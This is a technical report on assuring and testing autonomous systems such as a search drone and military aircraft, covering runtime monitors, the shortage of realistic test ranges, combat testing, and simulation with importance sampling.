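Runtime assurance does not require a proof about the complex controller. The usual design, the Simplex architecture, runs it alongside a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains all the states in which no accident has occurred, from the smaller recovery region, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The switch to the backup has to happen inside the recovery region, because a drone one metre from a wall has not crashed but may be unable to stop.

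Suppose the route planner flies the drone towards a wall at speed *v*. The backup controller does nothing except brake at 4 metres per second squared and hover. Up to 0.25 seconds can pass between a distance measurement and the start of braking, and the range sensor can be wrong by a metre. The safe limit, in metres from the wall, is then

0.25*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4) + 1.

At 8 metres a second the limit is 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 metres, and at 4 metres a second it is 4 metres. A monitor compares the measured distance to the wall with this limit many times a second. If the drone reaches the limit, a switch disconnects the route planner and gives control to the backup, which stops the drone before it hits the wall.

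The team has to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but it does not have to establish why the planner was flying at a wall. It also has to check the assumptions behind the formula. For example, a strong tailwind could reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared, and the drone would then need almost 3 metres more to stop.

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map and takes control when the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may have passed out or misjudged the height of the ground.

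For some systems, verifying a backup in advance is as hard as verifying the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the system can always return to the most recent plan that passed the check. The paper proves that the architecture is safe and applies it to simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

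### Errors that a monitor cannot detect

A monitor can act only on what it measures. If reflected satellite signals make the drone's position reading wrong by forty metres, a monitor that uses the same reading to keep the drone away from the ambulance helicopter will not detect the error. The wall monitor would fail similarly if thick smoke hid the wall from the range sensor, because it would apply a correct formula for the safe limit to a false distance.

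Some errors never bring the system near a physical limit. If the detector labels a survivor as rubble, the drone continues along its route at a safe height and speed and marks the street as searched. Haugh and colleagues warned in 2018 that a monitor would also have to intervene when a system misinterprets its surroundings or makes a bad decision, and that these cases would not always be easy to detect.

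*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex principle from control to perception. Copies of a learned component can fail together, as separately written programs can, so the architecture relies on different algorithms or sensors. For the drone, a laser range-finder and simple geometry could detect a solid object ahead without identifying it. This helps with walls and cables but not with survivors, because nobody has a simple, verifiable algorithm for deciding that a warm patch is not a person.

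A sensitive monitor also creates problems. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the radar in Tesla's cars gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that Autopilot ignored those signals and relied on the driver to avoid them. Haugh and colleagues suggest that an enemy could exploit a sensitive monitor by creating illusions of nearby objects, which could repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance and keep it from carrying out its mission.

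### Research needs since 2018

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues listed ten problems in testing autonomous systems and several lines of research that might help. Formal methods have made the clearest progress since then. Haugh and colleagues described fairly tight limits on the size of system these methods could handle, but the tools have since handled a network of 138 million parameters, though only for narrow claims. They also warned that any change to a system could invalidate its proofs. That is now a minor problem for small networks, because a computer can recheck all the ACAS Xu claims in at most six hours after retraining. Their third reservation, that formal methods cannot assure every desired property, still applies to perception.

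Research on monitors has produced new architectures, including the two described above, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work that combines proofs at the design stage with monitoring during operation. But a proof about one fixed network cannot address other problems on the 2018 list, including how far crews trust a machine, what happens when several systems interact, and how a system changes if it continues to learn.

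More flights cannot replace this research. There would still be too few to reveal very rare failures or to cover all the inputs a proof would, and flights often leave the cause of a failure unclear.

To verify perception, researchers most need a way to specify what a component must recognise. Image generators offer a starting point, but they would have to measure how well the generated images cover real ones. Researchers also need a definition of correct output. Sparrow and colleagues point out that this definition depends on the mission, because an internal map needs only the information that the system will use. A drone's map can be accurate but inadequate if, for example, it records where the walls are but not which are unstable.

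Proofs must also cover systems with several learned parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts in which each component guarantees something about its output if its input meets a stated condition. The drone's planner might guarantee 5 metres of clearance if the position error is below 3 metres. The receiver would have to guarantee that the error stays below that limit, which it cannot do among reflecting walls, so a monitor should report that the planner's guarantee no longer holds. A learned detector is harder to include because nobody can state the condition under which it is always right.

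The tools are beginning to handle combinations of networks. The 2026 contest introduced a file format that lets engineers state claims about more than one network. Two tools also settled all 80 claims about the stability of a small flying robot under a learned controller. In that problem, however, a second network approximated the robot's physics, so the proofs apply to a real robot only to the extent that this network predicts its motion accurately.

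The system also needs calibrated uncertainty. A detector is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the alarms it reports with 80 per cent confidence are real. Suppose that 160 of 200 such alarms are people in clear air, but only 100 of 200 are in smoke. A rule that sends the drone down for a second look whenever confidence falls below 70 per cent would not respond to any of the 100 false alarms in smoke, because the detector still reports 80 per cent confidence.

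Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. More training pictures may help the drone recognise dust-covered survivors, but if a patch of three warm pixels could equally be a person or a dog, the drone has to fly closer. Two tools in the 2026 contest can use conformal prediction to give guarantees that hold with a stated probability. This method scales to larger networks than exact proof does, but it assumes that new data resemble the data used to set it up, which is doubtful after an earthquake in an unfamiliar town.

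Testers also need to record why a system chose an action. For each decision, the drone could store:

- the sensor data and the software version
- every object the detector marked, with its confidence and estimated position
- the actions the planner considered and the score it gave each one
- the action it chose and any intervention by the monitor

If the drone passes over a dummy, the team can check whether the camera captured it, whether the detector marked it, and whether the planner evaluated descending. The planner might have given descending a low score because the battery was nearly empty, in which case retraining the detector would not help.

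A fatal crash in 2018 shows the value of such records. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck a pedestrian in Arizona, and Sparrow and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, could only list possible causes. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged her position, expected her to move clear in time, or left the response to the safety driver. Using the car's stored data, the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

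Haugh and colleagues note that a complete description of a network's internal state is usually too complicated for a person to understand, while a small selection of measurements may omit the cause of an action. Some developers are designing systems that produce explanations of their own actions. Testers would still have to compare those explanations with the internal measurements, because an explanation can be plausible without identifying what determined the action.

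## The shortage of realistic test sites

Proofs and monitors cannot show whether the search drone finds people, so the fire service still has to test it in flight. Few places are both realistic and safe enough for this. An open field is safe but has no rubble, smoke or reflected satellite signals, while a damaged street may have all three but also has residents. The best evidence on the shortage comes from the US military, which runs a national network of test ranges and still has trouble finding room to test autonomous systems.

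### What a realistic site must supply

A test site needs the ground and weather in the system's operating envelope. A fire service can build a rubble pile, but it has to wait for fog. If fog forms on one day in twenty, a team that needs five foggy days should expect to wait about 100 days. The site also needs the other actors the system would encounter, such as volunteers, vehicles, stray dogs and a helicopter crew, and a military site needs an opponent who reacts to the system.

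A test site needs enough room for the drone to fail safely. If the drone loses contact at 15 metres a second with 20 minutes of battery left, it could come down anywhere within 18 kilometres. To keep people out of that zone around a search area one kilometre square, the team would have to close about 1,090 square kilometres. With an independent cut-off that stops the motors within five seconds, the drone would travel up to 75 metres before the motors stopped and about 50 more while falling from a height of 60 metres. Ignoring wind, the team would then have to close only about 1.6 square kilometres. The smaller closure is safe only if the cut-off works when everything else has failed, so the team has to verify the cut-off separately.

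Ground truth has to be much more accurate than the system under test. Suppose the drone's position errors are typically 4 metres and those of the reference survey are 3. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres, which overstates the drone's error by a metre. With a reference accurate to 0.3 metres, the difference is 4.01 metres. The site also needs a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as cameras on surveyed masts, because the walls that cause errors in the drone's positions would also cause errors in a satellite tracker carried by a walking volunteer.

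Data collection is also a problem at military ranges. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports in the fiscal 2024 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources* that the quality of position data varies between ranges, and sometimes between aircraft in one test. It also found too few instruments for recording the radio signals present during a test. If a drone's control link drops and nobody recorded the nearby signals, the team may be unable to tell whether jamming or a loose aerial caused it.

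Testers also have to store and move the records. A camera with 300,000 pixels that takes 30 uncompressed colour frames a second produces about 49 gigabytes in a half-hour flight, and over 14 terabytes in the 299 flights of the failure-free test. Sending one flight's video over a 100-megabit connection takes about 65 minutes. That is tolerable for one drone making two flights a day, but not for a dozen drones with several sensors each. Speed matters because evaluators often need one day's results to choose the next day's tests, according to the National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021), a chapter of a study of the Pentagon's ranges. Data can take weeks to reach the analysts if nobody prioritizes the transfer.

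Finally, the site's managers have to let the system act. If a safety pilot takes over every time the drone nears a wall, the test mostly measures the pilot. This is harder when software controls a weapon and nobody can generally predict the software's decisions. Conrad Grant, chief engineer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, asked the National Academies how a range can protect everyone else on it in that case.

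### Evidence of the shortage

In August 2023 the Pentagon published a report connected with a DOT&E-led workshop on testing AI. According to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024), the report concluded that no test range could yet test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, and that proper tests required capabilities none of the national ranges had.

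*Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021), a National Academies report, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. Its committee visited a representative sample of ranges, in person or online, and heard from military, technical and budget experts. On several visits, members heard that the ranges were completely unprepared for systems running AI. The range system dates from the Second World War and the years after it, and its most significant updates came during the Cold War, according to the report. One witness, Joshua Marcuse of Google, recalled an Army test facility whose staff had trouble keeping track of paper copies of their results.

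The situation had changed little by September 2025, when a Department of Defense guidebook described the department's test infrastructure as outdated and designed for older kinds of system. It judged the simulation tools for realistic tests of autonomy, and the infrastructure for safety and human-machine teams, to be undeveloped or in their infancy. The department intends to add a guide to ranges and tools suited to autonomy in a later edition. The guidebook also describes investments that are "revolutionizing" preparation for future warfare, but most of these are networks, cloud services and data tools, several of them still under development, so test teams can still be short of places to book now.

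DOT&E's annual lists make it possible to see what changed in a year. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, summarised the fiscal 2024 edition as a lack of facilities, tools and expertise for technologies that include AI. The table sets some of its entries beside those in DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025:

| Need | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
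|---|---|---|
| Jammers and radar emitters | No US range has enough | Greater number and variety still needed |
| Accurate position records | Quality varies between ranges | Investment still needed |
| Two ships that track missile tests | Ageing, with a funding gap | $530 million appropriated; replacements due in fiscal 2030 and 2031 |
| Remote-controlled ship for missile-defence tests | Shipyard delays | Near the end of its life; replacement needed |
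| Submarines that torpedoes can actually hit | Navy investigating old submarines | Navy still investigating |
| Hypersonic targets | More sophisticated ones needed | First flight of such a target; more sophisticated ones still needed |

Only the tracking ships and the hypersonic targets show clear progress, and even with funding the ships will take about five years. For uncrewed systems, the 2025 edition calls for test environments that stay in place between projects, with safe space, allocated radio frequencies and instruments to record effects on the mission. The 2024 edition had a separate section on AI and autonomy, but the 2025 edition spreads the subject across other headings, which makes progress harder to follow.

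These sources are better evidence that the shortage exists than of its size. Testers have an interest in better ranges, and DOT&E's legal duties include recommending them, so one would expect a long list every year. DOT&E also has fewer people to track the shortfalls after the staff cuts that GAO examined. None of the lists includes the number of autonomy tests that projects cancelled, delayed or simplified because they had nowhere to run them. That number would show how much the shortage affects testing.

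### Safety rules for machines without crews

Range safety rules were developed for crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends broader rules that account for the different risk to life when nobody is aboard. It accepts that the failure of a large uncrewed machine can still be expensive and disruptive.

The Navy can test a ship's defences more realistically without a crew aboard. Safety restrictions prevent aerial targets from flying close to crewed ships or directly at them, so tests on those ships never subject the last line of defence to a realistic attack. The Navy therefore installs the combat systems of various ships on an old destroyer and steers it by remote control. DOT&E reports that targets can fly close enough to this ship for testers to learn things about its defences that they cannot learn from other tests. Torpedo tests have a similar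 restriction. The Navy normally sets an unarmed torpedo to pass above or below the target submarine, so testers do not observe the final approach and impact.

Removing the crew also removes people who could prevent an accident, a risk the Department of Defense stresses. Teams may have to test an autonomous system before they fully understand its hazards, and participants in a 2022 workshop on testing such systems rated safety as the most critical challenge. CNAS is mainly concerned with risk to a crew, while the department's warning also covers bystanders and other range users. A range could address both concerns by strictly limiting danger to anyone outside the machine and letting the project decide how many machines it is willing to lose. The fire service's closed area and motor cut-off follow this principle.

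### Why ranges can rarely jam satellite navigation

Jamming is a routine condition in war and one of the hardest to reproduce at home. DOT&E reports a shortfall in the ability to jam or spoof GPS often, and at several ranges at once, "at times due to FAA regulations". (Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, manages civil airspace.)

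A range can fence off land, but radio waves cross the fence. GPS signals are extremely weak when they arrive, at roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A jammer that radiates power *P* equally in all directions delivers

*P* × (*λ* / 4π*d*)²

to a simple aerial at distance *d* with a clear line of sight, where *λ* is the wavelength, about 0.19 metres. For a 10-watt jammer and an airliner 100 kilometres away, this comes to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ watts, or some 1,600 times the strength of the GPS signal. A receiver can reject a good deal of interference because it knows the pattern of the signal it wants, but there is a limit. Range staff can point the jammer downwards, use hills as a screen or lower the power. Each of these measures also restricts the area in which the system under test meets realistic jamming.

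Commercial demand makes the problem worse. The National Academies describe strong competition for both the land and the radio frequencies that operational testers have used for decades. In 2021 they recommended that the Pentagon identify the bands it most needs for operations and testing, so that the government doesn't sell them. They also proposed a study of large enclosed test facilities for signals unsuitable for open-air use. Otherwise, they warned, the services would field weapons untested against certain threats.

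An enclosure stops test signals from escaping, but it doesn't reproduce much of the setting. The fire service could feed artificial satellite signals into the drone's receiver through a cable to learn how the software responds to a false position, but this wouldn't show how signals bounce around a particular street while the drone banks and its frame blocks part of the sky.

### Targets, secrecy and separate budgets

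Ranges also lack suitable targets for military systems to detect or fight. The Navy's supersonic target, the GQM-163, cannot reproduce the evasive manoeuvres of the missiles it represents. The Army has no fighter aircraft of its own for testing air-defence sensors. It used to borrow Air Force aircraft stationed beside White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, but those have moved away.

For ground targets, DOT&E wants movable, full-size shells of enemy vehicles with the right reflectivity, coatings, camouflage and decoys. These details matter because a learned detector may respond to a feature that only the copies share. If a range owns four plywood trucks and the detector finds them on 96 of 100 passes, the tester has good evidence that it can find those four, but little evidence that it can find the hundreds of real trucks it might encounter.

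Secrecy makes each test slower and more expensive. A realistic exercise may combine unclassified video, a secret jammer and an aircraft with still more restricted sensors. The National Academies found that the Eglin range in Florida could not support several levels of classification in the way such tests need. They advise against the easy solution of treating every record as if it had the highest classification present. Under that practice, the engineer who wrote a detector may be unable to see the log needed to explain its failure. Some tests never take place in the open, because a rival could watch them and learn what the system can do.

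Even a good site may serve only the project that built it. The Department of Defense says that individual programmes built most of the few existing facilities for testing autonomy for their own use, so later programmes may have to build the same thing again. The National Academies thought that several other programmes could benefit from the models of enemy weapons in the F-35 fighter's simulation environment, but found no clear way to share them.

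Project leaders have sensible reasons not to build shared test sites. Suppose a site costs $10 million and would save each of five projects $3 million. Together the projects would gain $5 million, but any project that built the site alone would lose $7 million. It would also have no reason to keep paying for repairs after its own tests ended. A shared site therefore needs an owner with its own budget. The National Academies also recommended relaxing the spending targets for the first two years of test modernisation projects, because such projects spend money slowly at the start.

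### What the remedies have delivered

DOT&E responded to the lack of ranges by taking instruments to the test site. DiNardo reported a move towards portable test kits for AI and autonomous systems. Kits suit the fire service well, because it could take trackers, radio recorders and data storage to a building awaiting demolition. But a kit does not provide closed airspace or permission for jamming. In its fiscal 2025 list, DOT&E was still asking for mobile radio recorders and lasting test environments for uncrewed systems, so the kits had evidently not met the need.

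DOT&E reports that a data system called CHEETAS helped B-52 upgrade programmes and hypersonic weapon tests move data faster. The Air Force and Navy have used Open-Air Battle Shaping, which connects real aircraft and ground systems to computer models of weapons. When a modelled missile hits, the system removes the target from the exercise in real time. Crews get a realistic fight without live missiles, although the outcome is only as accurate as the missile model.

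The X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to fly under experimental software, carries safety pilots, which removes another obstacle to testing. The Air Force and DARPA announced in 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 flights in an AI dogfighting programme between December 2022 and September 2023, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This is fast for a crewed aircraft. Twenty-one flights can reveal faults and check a simulation, but they are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

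In July 2025 Hegseth told officials to designate at least three national ranges for drones, with varied terrain that includes water. An earlier civil programme suggests that designation alone may not be enough. The US Department of Transportation named ten proving grounds for automated vehicles in January 2017 but gave them no federal money for the role. It withdrew the designations in 2018, which ended the national programme, though the sites themselves remained.

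The European Union's shared Testing and Experimentation Facilities began work in 2023, with more than €220 million from the EU and national governments over five years. Four networks cover farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. They offer developers specialist staff and both physical and virtual sites, from farm fields to hospitals. Sharing the facilities directly addresses the problem of sites that serve only one project. It adds less to public knowledge, because a company that pays to test its own product has little reason to publish a failure.

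Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where developers work on a system under an authority's supervision before releasing it. Amendments in 2026 extended the original deadline of August 2026. A developer who follows the agreed plan in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the act but remains liable for damage. Article 58 governs how sandboxes operate, and Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data in them for projects in the public interest.

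Under Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, developers can test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need an approved plan and, normally, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last six months, with one extension of six more, and its organisers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That condition is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants but harder to meet for a machine that acts physically, since nobody can reverse a collision. The act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't address the problems on military ranges. A sandbox provides supervision and legal certainty, but developers must still find a physical site, such as a rubble pile, and the crew and instruments for the test.

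Shared test sites have worked best for road vehicles, largely because developers could move from closed tracks to public roads. At Mcity, a 32-acre mock town that the University of Michigan opened in 2015 at a cost of about $10 million, teams can repeat a dangerous encounter at a junction as often as they like. California lets companies test on ordinary streets if they hold a permit and report their crashes. Permit holders drove about nine million test miles there in the year to November 2023. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. California offers a huge, realistic test site at little public cost, but residents share the risk, and the arrangement depends on a regulator that can withdraw permission.

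### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine can offer the things that are hardest to supply on domestic ranges: intense jamming, real targets, an enemy who adapts and commanders willing to try unfinished equipment. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed group that supports Ukrainian defence technology, invited foreign companies to send it weapons for testing. Each company trains Ukrainian crews online, a unit uses the equipment at the front, and the company receives a report. Brave1 told Reuters it had interest from abroad but would not name the companies that had signed up. In early 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies would be able to train AI models on the country's combat data.

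The American company Skydio sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine, where jamming interfered with them. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the drones had not been very successful at the front, and the company used what it learned there to design its next one. According to DOT&E, no US range had enough jammers to reproduce those conditions.

Combat is a poor setting for measurement. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 50, and their logs are lost. Of the 50 that return, 45 have completed their missions. A developer who sees only the recovered logs would calculate a success rate of 90 per cent, when the true rate is 45 per cent. Crews also choose when to use a new weapon, and they may save it for easy missions or try it only when everything else has failed. Often nobody can establish what was at the target, so the developer has to rely on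 a soldier's judgement. That judgement is valuable, particularly on whether a crew would use the drone again, but it isn't enough to calculate a precise error rate.

A combat test cannot be repeated under the same conditions. If a new version of a drone does better in May than the old one did in March, the cause may be the software, the weather, a more experienced crew or a change in Russian jamming. Flying both versions on the same days, in random order, would separate some of these causes, but it would also require soldiers to use what may be the worse drone for the sake of the comparison.

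The results may not transfer to other wars either. A detector that works over Ukrainian fields against Russian vehicles may not work at sea, in a jungle or against another country's jammers. For developers outside Ukraine, the front is most useful for revealing faults and conditions that nobody had listed. Engineers can then reproduce these on a range, where they can vary one condition at a time.

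### Whether land is the real constraint

Some systems need more land and airspace than test ranges have. DOT&E reports that modern weapons can reach far beyond the airspace over the open-air ranges. It wants long overland corridors for missile tests, because shots over the ocean do not produce the data it needs on how well a missile destroys a realistic target at full range. Testing powerful jamming also requires long distances. The National Academies suggested a strategy for using allied countries' ranges, which could add space but would bring security risks.

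Small drones and ground robots need much less room, and for them the other shortages look more serious. A reliable cut-off reduced the closed area for the fire service's drone from 1,090 square kilometres to 1.6. The Navy made its missile-defence tests realistic by taking the crew off a ship. Existing ranges could also make better use of their space. The National Academies recommended giving the Pentagon's test resource office more authority over disputes inside ranges, where one group's equipment can interfere with another's tests.

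Places that resemble a collapsed town already exist. Disaster City, a 52-acre training ground in Texas, has rubble piles and wrecked buildings, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated rescue robots there. A fire service that hired such a site, however large, would still need tracking instruments, someone to maintain them between visits, and permission to fly a drone with nobody at the controls. It would also need a chief willing to accept several crashes before the drone was good enough to use.

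## Testing in simulation and checking the simulation

The fire service can crash a simulated drone a thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anyone or closing any airspace. What it learns from those crashes depends on whether a real drone would have crashed in the same circumstances, and it can find that out only by flying some of the same missions with a real drone.

### From software alone to live flights

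The search drone's software reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors. In a software-only simulation, a program supplies artificial sensor readings, calculates how the software's commands would move the drone, and generates the next readings from its new position. When the drone descends to check a false alarm, the simulated view changes with its position, whereas stored images cannot respond to its movement. If a half-hour mission takes a minute to simulate, 1,000 computers can run 1.44 million missions a day.

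The Department of Defense advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulation where practical, and to use a simulator that the government owns, so that the developer's goals don't influence the results. A buyer may have to negotiate access to the system's software in the contract. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation can make its behaviour less realistic.

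The next step is to put real equipment on a bench. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's own computer runs the software while a simulator feeds it signals at the rate they would arrive in flight. This exposes faults that a powerful office computer hides, such as a detector that is too slow on the drone's small processor. But the bench runs at the speed of the clock. It can complete 48 half-hour missions a day, so matching the 1,000 computers would take 30,000 benches. (The Department of Defense uses the abbreviation HITL for "human in the loop", a different test in which a person works with the software in a virtual world.)

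Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real and simulated participants. Live participants are real people with real equipment in a real place. Virtual participants are real people operating simulated equipment, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. Constructive participants are simulated people operating simulated equipment. The fire service could fly its drone over a rubble pile while a pilot in a simulator flies an ambulance helicopter through the same airspace and a computer adds eleven more drones. The real drone receives the positions of the other aircraft by radio and has to keep clear of them, but a near miss with the helicopter endangers nobody because the helicopter is simulated.

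Connecting all this takes specialists and expensive tools. The team has to convert between the different ways simulation platforms represent rotation and keep the platforms' clocks synchronized. If the helicopter flies at 50 metres a second and its position arrives a fifth of a second late, the drone will steer around a point 10 metres behind it. The drone's camera shows empty sky where the helicopter should be, so the exercise tests how the planner uses reported positions but not whether the drone can spot a helicopter. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive participants and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

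### Why rare failures need simulation

If the drone hits a wall on one mission in a million, a team flying twice a day would wait about 1,370 years, on average, for the first crash. Measuring a failure rate this low takes many runs even in a simulator. If the failure probability is *p*, then *n* missions produce about *np* failures, with a typical random variation of √(*np*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million missions. The 1,000 computers would need 69 days to run them, and would have to start again whenever the software changed.

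Almost all of those missions would be uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of mission *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. The team draws *n* missions from the altered simulation and estimates the failure rate as

(1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

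where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if mission *x*ᵢ ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failure that the team has made 500 times too common therefore counts as one five-hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the drone crashes when a strong gust strikes just as its receiver loses the satellite signal. Each event occurs on one mission in 1,000, independently of the other. The team alters the simulation so that each occurs on half of missions, and the drone then crashes on a quarter of them. To correct for the change, the team weights each crash by (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or four in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, the true crash rate. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 300 runs instead of 100 million.

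The method requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero for every mission that could end in failure. Suppose the drone also crashes on one mission in 100,000 because its computer overheats on hot days, but the team simulates only cool days. The estimate stays at one in a million, although the true rate is 11 times as high. More runs narrow the stated margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Including hot days at their natural frequency meets the requirement but barely helps. An overheating crash has a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in 300 runs. If one appeared in a run with neither a gust nor a lost signal, its weight would be about 4, and the estimate would jump to about one in 75. If the set of 300 runs were repeated endlessly, the estimates would average out to the true rate, but nearly every one would be badly wrong. The team can aim some runs at overheating, but only if it already suspects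 that overheating is a problem.

### Training simulated traffic to cause crashes

Choosing *q* is easy when two known events cause the crash, but much harder on a road, where a crash can depend on hundreds of small choices by other drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained a neural network to choose *q*. Most of their simulated vehicles behave as recorded human drivers do. At certain moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The researchers then weight each crash by *P*/*q*.

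The network learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward is higher when the crash estimate varies less. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so the network would normally have little to learn from. The researchers therefore deleted every moment at which no crash was likely within about a second and joined up the rest. In an experiment where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network learned the task, while an identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

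Feng and colleagues compared how many tests ordinary and trained traffic needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
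| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so the tests were partly live and partly constructive. To check the results for the two-lane highway, the researchers also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in the ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the margin of error.

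Comparison with the ordinary drives revealed a problem in another version of the training, in which the network generated its own training data. The traffic it produced led to an estimated crash rate that was too low, even though the network caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress. A team that adopts the method because it cannot run millions of ordinary drives could not make this comparison.

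Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results in ordinary simulated traffic. How closely they match results on a real road depends on how well the simulation reproduces that road. The study varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, but left out weather, roadworks and lost signals. The track tests with virtual vehicles could not measure how reliably the car's sensors detect real ones.

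The speed-up also depends on the car being tested. In the 2023 study, the traffic still made testing about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing when the researchers switched to a second simulated car without retraining the traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses the loss of efficiency in accelerated tests when the car under test differs from the model used to design them. A developer may therefore have to adapt the traffic to each new version of a car.

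A team that only wants to find faults can drop the weights and reward a program for every failure it causes. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) report that their program learned to fill the scene with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped in the middle of its drive. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how often such fog occurs. In the crash-seeking experiment by Feng and colleagues, three vehicles surrounded the car and together caused a crash. Engineers have to examine such cases individually, because some may have been unavoidable for any driver.

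Researchers are still trying to solve the shortage of useful moments in training. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes giving the learning program a continuous measure of risk, so that it also gets guidance during uneventful driving. A digital twin is a simulation built to match a particular real place or machine.

### Simulators learned from recordings

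Engineers write the physics of an ordinary simulator by hand. A learned world model is instead a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will show next, given what the vehicle does. In February 2026 Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says the model generates camera images and laser-scanner data, and can produce events its cars would almost never encounter, such as a tornado.

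World models could help with smoke, dust and wet asphalt, which are hard to draw convincingly in hand-written simulators. But they are harder to trust for estimating failure rates. They learn from recordings, which contain few crashes, so they have the least data on the events that matter most. Importance sampling also requires the real probability of each scene, and a world model can generate a convincing video of a survivor stumbling out of smoke without providing an estimate of how often that happens. A world model also has no separate braking formula that an engineer could check against measured stopping distances, as a hand-written simulator does.

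The 2026 digital-twin paper cites promising results on how well a car drives on highways when its controller uses a world model. A controller can drive well with a model that is right about ordinary traffic and wrong about crashes, but a crash estimate from that model would be wrong.

### Checking a simulator against flights

The most informative check uses paired runs. The team flies a mission, records the wind, light, smoke and positions of the dummies, and then runs the same mission in the simulator. Suppose it does this for 200 flights with two different simulators:

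| Outcome of each pair | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both drones fail | 14 | 2 |
| Only the real drone fails | 4 | 16 |
| Only the simulated drone fails | 2 | 14 |
| Neither fails | 180 | 168 |

The real drone failed 18 times, and the simulated drone failed 16 times in each simulator. Simulator A reproduced 14 of the 18 real failures. Simulator B reproduced only two, about as many as expected by chance, so a developer could not rely on it to identify dangerous conditions. Comparing only average failure rates would miss this difference between the simulators.

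The team should also compare the causes of the misses. If the real drone missed a dummy because a gust blurred the image, and the simulated drone missed it because of smoke, the agreement is a coincidence.

The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the mean. Suppose the drone's position errors average 3 metres both in flight and in simulation, but their standard deviation is 1.5 metres in flight and 0.5 in simulation. If both sets of errors roughly follow a bell curve, the simulated drone exceeds the five-metre limit about once in 30,000 finds and the real one about once in 11.

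Engineers will adjust the simulator until it matches the flights. After that, they cannot use those flights as independent evidence of its accuracy, for the same reason that developers cannot score a detector on its training images. The team should leave some flights out of this tuning, record the simulator's predictions for them, and compare the predictions with what happened.

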